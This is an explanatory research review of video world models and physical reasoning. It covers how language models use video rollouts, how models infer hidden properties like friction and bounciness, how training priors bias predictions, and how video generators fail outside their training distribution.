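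A fair test would train the same model in both stages on the same questions, with the same feedback on its reasoning and answers but no videos in either stage. Zhou and colleagues did not include this control. The paper describes the first-stage model as "image-only" in one place, but that model learned from examples with rollouts and calls Helios on 23% of questions. A simpler test, with no retraining, would show the trained model rollouts from unrelated questions. If accuracy hardly fell, the videos would be contributing little.

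Robotics offers a reason to want this control. Some robot controllers learn to predict future video and actions together. *Dreaming when Necessary* (2026) reports that work on a system called Fast-WAM showed these controllers' advantage comes largely from training on video, not from generating futures while the robot is working.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model's reasoning is right. In Bourigault's test, 18% to 42% of correct answers, depending on the model, came with a physically invalid written account of the event.

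### Rejecting bad rollouts

Zhou and colleagues also showed the trained model rollouts of known quality:

| Rollout | Share accepted | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 92.3% | 88.7% |
| Low quality | 18.0% | 65.3% |
| Leaves out the key interaction | 15.7% | 63.6% |
| Physically inconsistent | 13.8% | 64.6% |
| Conflicts with the picture | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Badly corrupted | 9.0% | 63.0% |

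The language model clearly responds to the quality of the generated video, and its answers remain far better than guessing when the video is bad. But when its own reasoning was correct and the video was misleading, its final answer was wrong 18% of the time.

The paper's error rates for these decisions are harder to believe. The model accepted nine of 100 badly corrupted rollouts, and the paper reports 88.9% precision and 8.4% recall. Those figures imply that eight of the nine accepted rollouts were useful and that 95 of the 100 were useful overall, which makes no sense for corrupted video. Either the labels or the calculation must be wrong. The labels came from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, not from people. The acceptance rates do not depend on the labels, but the same model also supplied the penalties used in training.

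### When looking is worth it

*When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu et al., 2026) studies the same choice for a simpler kind of simulation, in which a world model shows how a scene would look from another position and no physical events occur. The paper reports that a language model correctly answered 62.0% of the questions in SAT, a spatial test, without imagined views and 66.6% when it always used them. Using the views only where they led to a correct answer would have given 75.3%. The views therefore changed 13.3% of all answers from wrong to right and 8.7% from right to wrong. Always generating them took about 30 times as long.

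These numbers give a rough rule. The views fixed 35% of the answers that would have been wrong (13.3 of 38.0) and spoiled 14% of those that would have been right (8.7 of 62.0). If *p* is the chance that the model is right without looking, then looking helps when:

*0.35 × (1 − p) > 0.14 × p*

That holds when *p* is below about 71%. The rule assumes that the two rates are the same for easy and hard questions and that the model has a good estimate of *p*, which Qian and colleagues' models seemed to lack.

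Yu and colleagues trained a small model to decide when to generate views and from where. It called the simulator on 92% of questions, partly because its reward subtracted 0.5 for a wrong answer without views but only 0.1 per camera movement for a wrong answer with them. With GPT-4o answering the questions, the policy still scored 77.3%, compared with 69.3% for a method that always explores many viewpoints, and used 3.6 views per question instead of 8.9. Most of its advantage therefore came from choosing better views, not from calling the simulator less often. Zhou and colleagues' model called Helios on under half of the questions, but each call produced a whole video that could go wrong in many ways.

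### Finding out whether a forecast deserves trust

How convincing a video looks is a poor guide to whether its physics is correct or whether it will lead to a good decision. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina et al., 2026) shows a sharp video in which a robot arm reaches its target, although the same action fails in reality. A second model's video of the same scene is blurred and ghostly but leads to the best available action.

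They propose deciding from the training data instead. Their models take an action as input and predict its result. To compare the action a planner prefers with an alternative, they compute:

*margin = predicted gain − model error × coverage gap*

The model error is measured on recorded clips held out of training. The coverage gap grows when the recordings contain few examples of either action. Suppose the preferred action has a predicted gain of 0.30 and the model error is 0.2. With a coverage gap of 1, the margin is 0.30 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.10, and the planner can trust the forecast. With a gap of 2, the margin is 0.30 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.10, and the planner should collect more recordings first, because generating more rollouts would not correct a consistent error.

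In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed such a test fell short of the best action by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The method needs recorded actions, so it can't be applied directly to a model such as Helios, which learned from ordinary video.

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule and proves why some such test is necessary. When an agent that relies on a world model fails, it may have ignored a correct forecast or followed a wrong one. The paper constructs cases in which the record of actions and outcomes is identical either way, so identifying the cause requires trying the action the agent did not take, however long the record is. The paper's rule lets an agent act on a forecast only if the predicted gain is larger than a bound on the error. On three software tool-calling benchmarks, none of which involved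 video forecasts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63.5% of the time alone, 50.8% when it always followed its world model and 91.6% with the rule.

The same ambiguity arises with video in *Dual Exam* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol chose actions and Seedance 2.5 generated what happened next, in 150 tasks of up to 20 steps. None of the tasks succeeded. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol had to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack. Seedance replaced the backpack with a smaller pouch, and GPT-5.6 Sol kept packing. Across all tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to only 9.2% of the visible errors within two steps. These rates come from an automated audit, and the results do not show which model caused each failure.

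### Predicting the motion before drawing it

All of these systems let the video model work out the physics and the language model judge the result. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhiZero*, reverse the roles. Their language model predicts the motion in a compact code, and a video model then draws it:

*p(V, z | I, c) = p(z | I, c) · p(V | I, z)*

Here *I* is the first frame, *c* a text prompt, *z* the code and *V* the video. Shang and colleagues trained a network to compress a four-second clip into *z*, which consists of 256 symbols from a vocabulary of 25,000, with 32 symbols for each of eight successive steps. A version of Wan2.2 had to rebuild the clip from those symbols and the first frame. Because the first frame shows what everything looks like, the symbols mostly record how things change. When the researchers changed the first frame but kept the symbols, the same pouring or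 spreading motion appeared in a different scene.

They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 5 million clips to predict the symbols from the first frame and a short prompt. The training prompts name only the action that starts an event, so they do not reveal the outcome.

PhiZero scored 41.2 on Physics-IQ Verified, slightly above the 40.6 that Zhang and colleagues reported for MiniMax-H3. PhiZero is built on Wan2.2-5B, which scored 21.2, or 26.6 with more detailed prompts. The gain over Wan2.2-5B cannot be attributed to the code alone, because Shang and colleagues did not fine-tune the ordinary Wan2.2-5B on the same clips.

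The code also gives PhiZero an explicit prior over motion, because the language model assigns a probability to every symbol. The program can therefore encode a real clip and compute how probable its motion was. On IntPhys 2, choosing the more probable clip of each pair was right 56.3% of the time, slightly below V-JEPA 2's 57.5%. Much better scores for generated video did not lead to much better recognition of impossible events.

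It is also unclear whether a special code is necessary. *Physis-Lang* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary language, fine-tuning existing video models on 183,000 clips with captions rewritten to spell out causes, physical laws and effects. This raised Cosmos3-Nano's score on Physics-IQ Verified from 40.2 to 43.4. In the same paper's tests, PhiZero scored 40.9, close to its original result. On PhyGround, where a language model grades how well videos follow physical laws, PhiZero scored 57.9 and Wan2.2-5B scored 62.7, although PhiZero had scored higher than Wan2.2-5B in its own paper. Small differences between these papers' results mean little, since the unmodified Cosmos3-Nano scored only 29.1 in Rädsch and colleagues' test.

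With either method, the language model has largely determined the outcome before the video model generates any frames, so the video is not independent evidence that the prediction is right.

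## Inferring hidden properties when the prior and the evidence disagree

PhiZero and similar systems predict an event from a picture and a prompt. These inputs are not enough when the outcome depends on a property the picture does not show, such as whether a steel ball is hollow or solid.

Bounciness is the easiest hidden property to infer from motion. It is measured by the coefficient of restitution, *e*, the speed at which two objects separate after a collision divided by the speed at which they approached. For a dropped ball, *e* is the square root of the ratio of bounce height to drop height, so a ball that falls 100 cm and rises 64 cm has an *e* of 0.8. Friction is harder to infer because its effect on motion depends on gravity. On a level surface, a sliding object's deceleration equals the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration. A puck that loses 2 m/s every second has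 a coefficient of about 0.2 on Earth, but the same motion on the Moon would imply about 1.2, so estimating friction from even a perfect measurement of motion requires assuming a value for gravity. Mass is harder still, because it usually affects an object's motion only when something pushes or hits the object.

### Reading a property from a clip

In *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether such properties can be inferred from the internal features of video world models. They simulated balls bouncing, liquids spreading on the ground and objects sliding to a stop, then trained probes on V-JEPA 2 and DynamiCrafter, a diffusion model that animates images, using 10,000 clips per property. The scores below are correlations between the predicted and true values.

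| Property | Model | Simulated clips like the training clips | Simulated clips with new lighting and viewpoints | Real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Elasticity | DynamiCrafter | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Viscosity | V-JEPA 2 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Viscosity | DynamiCrafter | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Friction | V-JEPA 2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Friction | DynamiCrafter | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

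On the real clips, a program that tracked the objects and measured their motion directly scored 0.80 to 0.87, so the clips contained the necessary information. Training the probes on some real friction clips, with different objects and surfaces from those in the test, raised the friction scores to 0.73 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.80 for DynamiCrafter. The features evidently contain information about friction in real footage, but a probe trained only on simulations does not extract it.

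Multimodal language models showed the opposite pattern. When GPT-4o had to pick the thicker of two liquids, it scored 0.99 on real clips, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only about 0.6 on simulated ones. Zhan and colleagues suspect that these models recognize the liquid and answer according to how thick it usually is. A prior based on appearance works well for coffee and maple syrup, but gives the wrong answer for a liquid that looks like coffee and is as thick as syrup.

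### Physion++

Inferring a property helps physical reasoning only if the model then applies it to a new event. *Physion++* (Tung, Ding and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that tests both steps with nine kinds of simulated scene, whose outcomes depend on mass, friction, elasticity or deformability. The question is always whether a red object will hit a yellow one.

In many of the scenes, the video starts with an event that reveals the hidden property, such as one domino toppling into another. A curtain then slides across while the program rearranges the objects. When the curtain opens, a new event begins, and the video stops before the outcome. The videos come in pairs whose new events start from the same image but end differently because the hidden property differs, so the starting image alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

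Tung and colleagues tested seven models, most of them trained on 2,000 videos per property. They scored each model on the full videos, on videos without the event that reveals the property, and on videos that also showed the outcome. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | With the revealing event | Without it | With the outcome shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCVD, a video diffusion model | 54.3% | 54.3% | 59.9% |
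| SlotFormer, which represents each object separately | 56.7% | 56.2% | 65.1% |
| DPI-Net, which works from exact 3D positions | 60.2% | 57.5% | 92.2% |

The revealing event made almost no difference to the models that worked from video. It raised SlotFormer's accuracy by the equivalent of about four of the 768 test videos. But SlotFormer was right only 65% of the time even when the video showed whether the objects touched, so much of its difficulty was in tracking the objects. DPI-Net improved from 60.1% to 75.9% on the mass scenes, which Tung and colleagues take as a possible sign that it had learned to infer mass. However, they also list the hidden properties among DPI-Net's inputs, and if it was given the mass, it didn't need to infer it.

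People also found the task hard, with the 200 participants answering correctly about 60% of the time. SlotFormer's answers correlated with theirs at only 0.12, the highest of any model, while the answers of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.37. The models did worse than people on the trials people found easy and better on the trials people found hard. Their advantage on the hard trials means little, because people scored below 33% on those trials and random guessing would score about 50%.

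All seven models were small by current standards. Tung and colleagues suggest that 2,000 videos may have been too few, and that videos of 13 to 20 seconds were too long for the models.

### Two futures from the same start

A model can also miss a hidden property because one value was so common in training that the model predicts it whatever the clip shows. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* tests for this with a benchmark called TailWorld. Its two-dimensional scenes show a disc colliding with a movable round pillar, and its three-dimensional scenes show a sphere colliding with a movable cylinder. The "rule" of a scene is its bounciness, the ratio of the two objects' masses, or both. Changing the rule does not change how the objects look.

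Suppose the disc hits a stationary pillar head-on at 2 m/s and no energy is lost. If the two weigh the same, the disc stops and the pillar moves off at 2 m/s. If the pillar is three times as heavy, the disc bounces back at 1 m/s and the pillar moves forward at 1 m/s. The two scenes are identical until the collision.

In each test, the model first receives a calibration clip in which a collision reveals the rule. It then receives the first half second of a new scene and predicts the next five seconds. Nothing collides in that half second, so only the calibration clip can identify the rule. The new scene follows the same rule but has different starting positions and speeds, so the model can't succeed by copying the clip's trajectory. For each test, the researchers also simulate the future under a rule that was common in training, to check whether a wrong prediction has shifted towards that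 future.

Rare rules always make up 5% of the training samples, while common rules make up 5%, 20% or 80%, which is 1, 4 or 16 times as many. All other rules share the rest, so their share falls from 90% to 15%. Training data with a 16-to-1 ratio of common to rare rules is therefore less varied as well as more repetitive, and the design does not separate the two effects.

### Weighing the clip against training frequency

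The paper's own method is Rule Inference for Transfer, or RIFT. It works on object positions that a separate network extracts from the video, so it is not itself a video world model. It predicts the next position *p* of each object with:

*pₜ₊₁ = 2pₜ − pₜ₋₁ + b(sₜ) + A(sₜ) z*

The first two terms continue the motion at constant speed. If an object was at 1.0 m and is now at 1.1 m, they put it at 1.2 m. A neural network computes *b* and *A* from the recent state *sₜ*. *b* is a correction that applies under every rule, and *A* gives the effect of the rule in the current situation. The rule is *z*, a short list of numbers that stays the same throughout a scene.

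Because the prediction is linear in *z*, finding the rule is a least-squares problem. In a simple case, *z* is a single number and *b* is zero. At one step *A* is 0.2 and the object ends up 0.06 m short of the constant-speed position. At another, *A* is 0.1 and the object is 0.04 m short. The equations are then 0.2*z* = −0.06 and 0.1*z* = −0.04, and the value that fits both best is −0.32. RIFT then keeps this *z* fixed and runs the equation forward from the new starting state.

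A short clip may not determine every number in *z*. RIFT therefore keeps a library of reference rules, one fitted to each training environment, and adjusts each reference to the clip. For reference *zₑ*, the cost of the best adjustment is:

*Eₑ = min over z of [ ½ ‖A z − r‖² + ½ (z − zₑ)ᵀ Λ (z − zₑ) ]*

*A* and *r* collect the equations from the whole clip. The first part measures how badly a rule fits the clip, and the second measures how far it has moved from the reference. *Λ* sets the penalty for moving. Suppose one entry of *z* stood for bounciness, the best fit to the clip alone was 0.4 and the reference was 0.9. The adjusted value would be 0.65 if the clip and the reference carried equal weight, and 0.45 if the clip carried nine times the weight.

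RIFT chooses the reference with the lowest value of:

*Eₑ − τ log nₑ*

The count *nₑ* is how often that environment appeared in training, and *τ* sets how much this matters. With *τ* = 1, the formula works like Bayes' rule with training frequency as the prior. A rare rule wins only if its cost is lower than the common rule's by more than *τ* log(*n*common / *n*rare). These are the thresholds, using natural logarithms:

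| Common rule's frequency relative to the rare rule | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 16 to 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 |

If each collision in a clip favoured the rare rule by 1.0, at 16 to 1 the rare rule would win after three collisions with *τ* = 1 and after two with *τ* = 0.5.

At *τ* = 0, the choice ignores how often each rule appeared in training and depends only on how well the rule fits the clip. This is safe when the clip is informative. When it is not, noise can make a rare rule fit best, much as equal priors made vanishing the best explanation for a ball that failed to reappear. Lowering *τ* makes most sense when training frequency reflects which events are easy to film or simulate instead of how often they happen. Even at *τ* = 0, training frequency still has one effect, because the network that computes *b* and *A* has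 had more practice with common rules.

### What the calibration clip changed

The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and true positions, both over the whole five seconds and at the end. GEPS, NCF and MaNGO are earlier methods for adapting to unfamiliar dynamics.

| Method | 2D, whole prediction | 2D, final position | 3D, whole prediction | 3D, final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
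| RIFT | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| MaNGO | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| GEPS | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| NCF | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, not trained on TailWorld | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wan2.2, not trained on TailWorld | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 1.17 |

RIFT's error was roughly half that of the best competitor in both settings, but GEPS was slightly better on total momentum in 2D and on kinetic energy in 3D.

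The experiments tested how much evidence RIFT needed by giving it no clip, a short clip ending 0.6 seconds after the first collision, or the full six seconds. Without a clip, its errors were relatively high. The short clip reduced them sharply at all three training ratios of common to rare rules, and with the full clip they were low at both 1:1 and 16:1. In 3D, RIFT had the lowest error of any method with either clip length. With the full clip, its results also depended less on *τ*, as expected from the threshold, because more collisions widen the gap in cost between the right and wrong rules.

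Swapping the calibration clip for one showing another rule, while keeping the starting state the same, moved RIFT's prediction in the right direction in every valid 2D case. Removing the step that adjusts the references to the clip hurt accuracy more than removing any other part of the method. The direct evidence of bias is an example with a rare rule, in which MaNGO's prediction after the collision stayed closer to the future under the common rule than to the true future. This example illustrates the bias, but one trajectory is little evidence of how often it happens.

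RIFT also had the lowest error on two sets of real pendulum recordings. It predicted three seconds of motion from half a second of it and a separate recording of the same setup. These recordings test whether a rule carries over to a new starting state. They do not test a common rule against a rare one, so all the evidence about rule frequency comes from simulation.

### Letting a network summarize the clip

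*PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network to DINO-WM, a latent world model that learns from recorded actions. Unlike RIFT, PhysiCalWorld works without object positions or an equation with a slot for the rule. The added network compresses a clip of an agent interacting with the scene into a single token, which DINO-WM receives with its usual input. During training, the clip and the event to predict come from different episodes with the same hidden properties. The token can therefore lower the prediction error by carrying information about those properties, without anyone labeling them.

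Training used 135 settings of the hidden properties, and testing used 15 new ones. Overlap is measured between the objects' predicted and true positions, and success is the share of 75 planning tasks completed.

| Task | Hidden property | Overlap without → with the clip | Success without → with the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | Centre of mass | 51.5% → 65.1% | 53.3% → 62.7% |
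| Moving a two-joint arm | Damping in the joints | 32.6% → 51.0% | 52.0% → 61.3% |
| Bouncing a ball into a cup | Energy lost on the table | 27.7% → 46.3% | 44.0% → 80.0% |
| Sliding a puck to a target | Puck mass, friction and air drag | 58.6% → 73.8% | 26.7% → 56.0% |

The planning gains on the block and the arm amount to seven tasks each, which could be luck, but those on the ball and the puck are much larger. Giving DINO-WM a longer history of frames helped far less, and on the puck it made both measures worse. The method depends on sorting the training clips by physical setting, which is easy in a simulator but, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, difficult with ordinary video.

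### Whether large video models share the bias

RIFT and the methods it beat learned from TailWorld's own collisions. Their results show how a lopsided training set can affect a model, but they don't show that large general video models have the same bias. The poor scores of Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Wan2.2 don't show this either, because we don't know how often each kind of collision appeared in their training footage, and their errors of half a metre could come from failing to depict the collision at all.

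Tests that ask a generator for unusual physics provide more relevant evidence. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten image-to-video models a first frame and a prompt stating the gravity, friction or starting speed. To estimate the value each generated video followed, they simulated the scene with many values and kept the one whose motion best matched the video. This procedure was off by 1% to 4% on videos with correct physics. On generated videos, the smallest errors of any model were 73.5% for gravity, 68.7% for friction and 53.5% for speed.

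The requested gravity had almost no influence on the gravity in the video. Within a scene, the rank correlation between the two was between −0.13 and 0.16 across the ten models, compared with 0.77 for correct videos. In one example, the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², but the motion in MiniMax-H3's video matched 11.8 m/s², more than Earth's 9.8. The model seems to have defaulted to familiar conditions. Training can weaken this effect. Fine-tuning a version of Wan2.2 on simulated videos with stated values cut its gravity error on new kinds of interaction from 140% to between 40% and 69%.

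In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) found a stranger pattern in three older open generators. They requested different values of gravity, friction and other properties in simple rendered scenes, and repeated each request with several seeds, which determine the random noise a diffusion model starts from. In CogVideoX's videos, objects fell at about 11.4 m/s² with one seed and about 7.1 m/s² with another, whether the prompt asked for 5, 15 or anything between. For bouncing balls, CogVideoX and DynamiCrafter gave a restitution of 0.97 to 1.00 whatever the request.

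Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that the models neither return to a single default, such as Earth's gravity, nor copy the nearest familiar case. Their results still fit a prior in a broader sense, in which a model ignores the request and samples from its own range of expectations. Its answers would then vary with the seed but not with the request. Those expectations need not match real-world frequencies, since real balls do not bounce back to nearly their full height.

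Some of the evidence is weak. Only five of the 18 combinations of model and property produced enough usable motion to estimate a response to the request, and two of those five estimates were too uncertain to rule out a correct response. Text is also a different kind of evidence from a clip. A model may not respond to "1.62 m/s²" because captions rarely contain such numbers, but still respond to footage of something falling slowly. Khanbayov and Kurban ran one small test of this, giving DynamiCrafter two frames in which the object's positions implied the property. The model did not respond to these either. Objects hardly fell, and sliding objects behaved as if the friction coefficient were about 1.7, although the true values ranged from 0.01 to 1.00. However, two frames provide much less evidence than a calibration clip, and the model generates only 16 frames.

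*Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) reports that current image and video generators do worse on rare physical interactions than on common ones. Lower scores on rare events could mean that a model never learned the rule, or that it learned the rule but its prior favors a different outcome. Telling these apart in a large model would require a test like TailWorld's, in which a clip demonstrates the rule and the training frequency is known.

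### A model that gives probabilities for any part of a scene

A prior's influence is easier to measure if the model outputs its probabilities directly. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (Venkatesh, Kotar et al., CVPR 2026) presents such a model, the Probabilistic Structure Integrator (PSI). PSI estimates the probability of any visual variable, such as the colour or motion of one patch, given any subset of the others.

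PSI is built like a language model. Each patch of a frame becomes a few tokens for its appearance and others for its optical flow, which is how far and in what direction it moves between two frames. Before each piece of content comes a pointer token giving its location:

*p₀, v₀, p₁, v₁, … , pₖ, vₖ*

Here each *p* is a location and each *v* is the content there. To ask about a new location, the program adds its pointer to the end of the sequence, and the network returns a probability for every possible content token. PSI trains on patches in random order, unlike a language model, which reads words in a fixed order, so any set of patches can serve as the evidence at test time. The network has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3 million video clips.

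Suppose PSI gives a patch a 60% chance of staying still, a 30% chance of moving 5 pixels to the right and a 10% chance of moving 10. The probability of motion is 40%, and the expected motion is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5 pixels. The program can then apply a "virtual poke" by adding a token that marks another patch as moved, and rerun the prediction. If the two patches are on the same object, the first patch's probability of motion should rise. The same method can identify which objects support others. When the program poked an object at the bottom of a stack, PSI predicted motion in the objects resting on it.

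Grouping the pixels that moved together after several pokes gave outlines of whole objects. SpelkeBench tests whether a model can outline things that move as a unit. On this test, these outlines had an average overlap of 0.68 with the correct ones, compared with 0.62 for SAM 2, a leading segmentation model trained on human annotations, and 0.58 for a version of PSI without the motion tokens.

Venkatesh and colleagues did not test mass, friction or bounciness, and their design would make that difficult. A poke specifies how far a patch moves, not how hard something pushes it, so a heavy box and a light one would respond to the same poke in the same way. The training sequences also contain only two frames, too few to show a ball falling, hitting the floor and rising again. With a version that took in longer clips, researchers could make the comparison in TailWorld directly by reading off the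 probability of each outcome before and after the model received the calibration clip.

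## How predictions fail outside the training distribution

Researchers call a scene out of distribution if it differs from a model's training videos, for example because a collision follows a rare rule. The term covers several kinds of difference, and a model can handle one well and another badly.

| What is unfamiliar | Example |
|---|---|
| A value | The model trained on balls moving at 1 to 4 m/s and has to predict one moving at 6 m/s. |
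| A combination | The model has seen balls hit jars and balls hit bars, but never a ball, a jar and a bar together. |
| The appearance | The model trained on clean animations of a pendulum and has to predict one filmed in a cluttered workshop. |
| The physical rule | A ball falls under the Moon's gravity instead of Earth's. |
| The time span | The model trained on five-second clips and has to continue a scene for a minute. |

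TailWorld and the requests for lunar gravity tested unfamiliar rules. The other differences are hard to test in a model trained on web video, because outsiders rarely know its footage well enough to tell which scenes are new to it. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024; published at ICML 2025) avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training models from scratch on simulated clips, so they knew every speed, size and object in the training data.

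### Speeds and sizes outside the trained range

Kang and colleagues used a two-dimensional physics simulator, Box2D, to make clips of coloured balls in an empty world ten units wide. Each clip has 32 frames and covers 3.2 seconds. The clips show three kinds of motion, each governed by a basic law:

- one ball moves sideways at constant speed (inertia)
- two balls collide head-on and lose no energy (conservation of energy and momentum)
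- one ball with some sideways speed falls under constant gravity (Newton's second law)

All the balls have the same density, so a ball's size reveals its mass.

The training clips showed only balls with radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4. For each law, the researchers trained diffusion models of 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. Each model receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast a ball is moving, and generates the rest. A program then uses colour to find the centre of each ball, calculates the ball's velocity in each frame, and averages the difference from the simulator's velocity.

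The researchers tested the models on new values within the trained ranges, and on radii of 0.3 to 0.6 and 1.5 to 2.0 and speeds of 0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6.0. These are the results for constant-speed motion:

| Video | Average velocity error |
|---|---|
| The true video, measured by the same program | 0.010 |
| 310-million-parameter model, values within the trained range | 0.012 |
| The same model, values outside the trained range | 0.427 |

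Within the training range, the model was almost as accurate as the measurement allowed. Outside it, an error of 0.427 put the ball about 0.43 units out of place after one second.

More data and larger models helped only within the training range, where the error fell from 0.022 for the smallest model trained on 30,000 clips to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million. Outside that range, a 90-million-parameter model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the number of clips rose from 30,000 to 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. For the other two laws, too, errors were about ten times as large outside the range as within it.

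Missing information does not explain the failure. In the collision clips, giving the model the starting state as numbers slightly increased the error outside the training range, and describing the state in words increased it considerably.

The average of 0.427 combines tests in which the size, the speed, or both were unfamiliar, so it does not show how the predictions go wrong. If the test speeds were spread evenly, a model that always used the nearest trained speed would be off by 0.6 on average for the slow balls and 1.25 for the fast ones. Further experiments examined the errors more directly.

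### Gaps inside the range

In one experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models only on speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball moving at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball sped up or slowed down towards one of them, which breaks the law of inertia. With a narrower gap, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Restoring part of the missing range also helped, even though the total number of clips stayed at 200,000.

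A similar test used collisions, with the two balls' starting speeds forming a two-dimensional grid. The model was trained on the grid with square regions removed. It did well on speed pairs in holes surrounded by training data, but badly on pairs outside the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training points. Suppose both balls have speeds from 1 to 4 in training, but no clip has both above 3. A collision with both balls at 3.8 lies outside the convex hull, although each speed is familiar on its own.

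The more ways scenes can vary, the harder it is for training data to cover every new scene. Suppose the training footage covers the middle 95% of values for each of ten independent properties, such as speed, size and camera angle. The probability that a new scene falls within all ten ranges is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about four in ten scenes would require the model to extrapolate on at least one property.

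### Evidence that models copy similar clips

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the most similar training clips instead of applying a general rule. They call this case-based generalization.

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model: A Physical Law Perspective* tests video models on balls moving more slowly than those in their training clips. One model trained on balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0, and another trained on the same clips plus their mirror images. Both were then tested on balls moving at 1.0 to 2.5. The first model made the slow balls too fast. The second sometimes made a ball reverse direction just after the opening frames, as if it had switched to a mirrored clip.

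The model cannot always be copying the case with the closest velocity. A ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so strict copying would never reverse the ball. The model reversed it only occasionally, which fits a looser account in which the model samples from several roughly similar cases.

The same effect may have raised the main reported error. According to the appendix, the researchers included mirrored clips in training unless they specified otherwise, and the out-of-range test covered ball speeds of 0 to 0.8. A ball that should move right at 0.5 but moves left at 2.5 has an error of 3.0, so a few reversals could noticeably raise the average.

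Another set of experiments tested which features of a clip determine what the model copies. The training clips always paired two features, and the test clips broke the pairing:

| Training clips | Opening frames in the test | What the model generated |
|---|---|---|
| Red balls and blue squares | A blue ball | A blue square |
| Red balls and blue squares | A red square | A red ball |
| Small red balls and large blue balls | A small blue ball | A blue ball that grew |
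| Slow red balls and fast blue balls | A slow blue ball | A blue ball that moved much faster |

In 1,400 tests of colour against shape, the model kept the colour and changed the shape every time. It also kept the colour in all 202 tests of colour against size. Kang and colleagues use all the pairings to rank the features by priority, with colour first, then size, velocity and shape. The evidence for size over velocity is weaker, since the model usually kept both and favoured size only at extreme values. The predictions stayed accurate in a control with only red balls, so the conflict between features caused the changes. Replacing the video compressor with the one from CogVideo gave the same order.

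The researchers suggest that the order reflects how many pixels would have to change. Turning a red ball blue alters nearly all of its pixels, while turning it into a square alters only those at the edges. To test this, they replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball in many more pixels because its centre is empty. The model then turned a red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring, so the order is not fixed. It is also unhelpful for physical inference, because shape determines whether an object rolls or slides, while colour usually has no effect on its motion.

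Khanbayov and Kurban compared copying with another explanation, in which a model moves towards a single default value. If *θ* is the requested value of a property such as gravity, the two accounts predict:

*default: θ̂ = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀*

*copying: θ̂ = min(θ, θ_edge)*

Here *θ̂* is the value in the generated video, *θ₀* is the default, *θ_edge* is the largest familiar value, and *α* is how far the model follows the request. Suppose the requested gravity is 25 m/s², the default is Earth's 9.8, the largest familiar value is 15, and *α* is 0.2. The default account predicts 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 9.8 = 12.8 m/s², and the copying account predicts 15 m/s².

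Neither account fitted any of the eight combinations of model and property for which Khanbayov and Kurban had enough usable videos. After correction for multiple tests, errors were reliably larger for unusual requests in only one of six comparisons, because the models failed to follow ordinary requests as well. Copying may therefore explain what happens when a model continues a clip, but it does not explain how these generators respond to written physical values.

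### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues found that scale did help with new combinations of objects. They tested this in PHYRE, a simulator of two-dimensional puzzles in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as jars, bars and fixed black balls, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 clips per combination. The set of six already included every pair of object types.

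The model received the first frame of a scene and generated the rest. Ten people then judged by first impression whether each video obeyed the laws of physics.

| Combinations in training | Training clips | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

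These figures are for the 456-million-parameter model. A 90-million-parameter model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos for 24% of new combinations.

Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should add more varied combinations rather than just more video. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because the number of clips rose along with the number of combinations. The results do suggest that six combinations were too few to teach general rules, since a model that predicted scenes with familiar combinations almost perfectly failed on two-thirds of the new ones. The 10% figure comes from only 100 test videos and measures whether a video looks plausible, not whether it shows the right outcome.

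The remaining errors were mostly objects that vanished or changed shape. In simpler tests, after training on clips in which either a square moved or a ball bounced off a wall, the model correctly showed both happening at once. But when none of the bouncing clips contained a red ball, a red ball sometimes disappeared after a collision. This fits the copying account, since the most similar training clips had no red ball.

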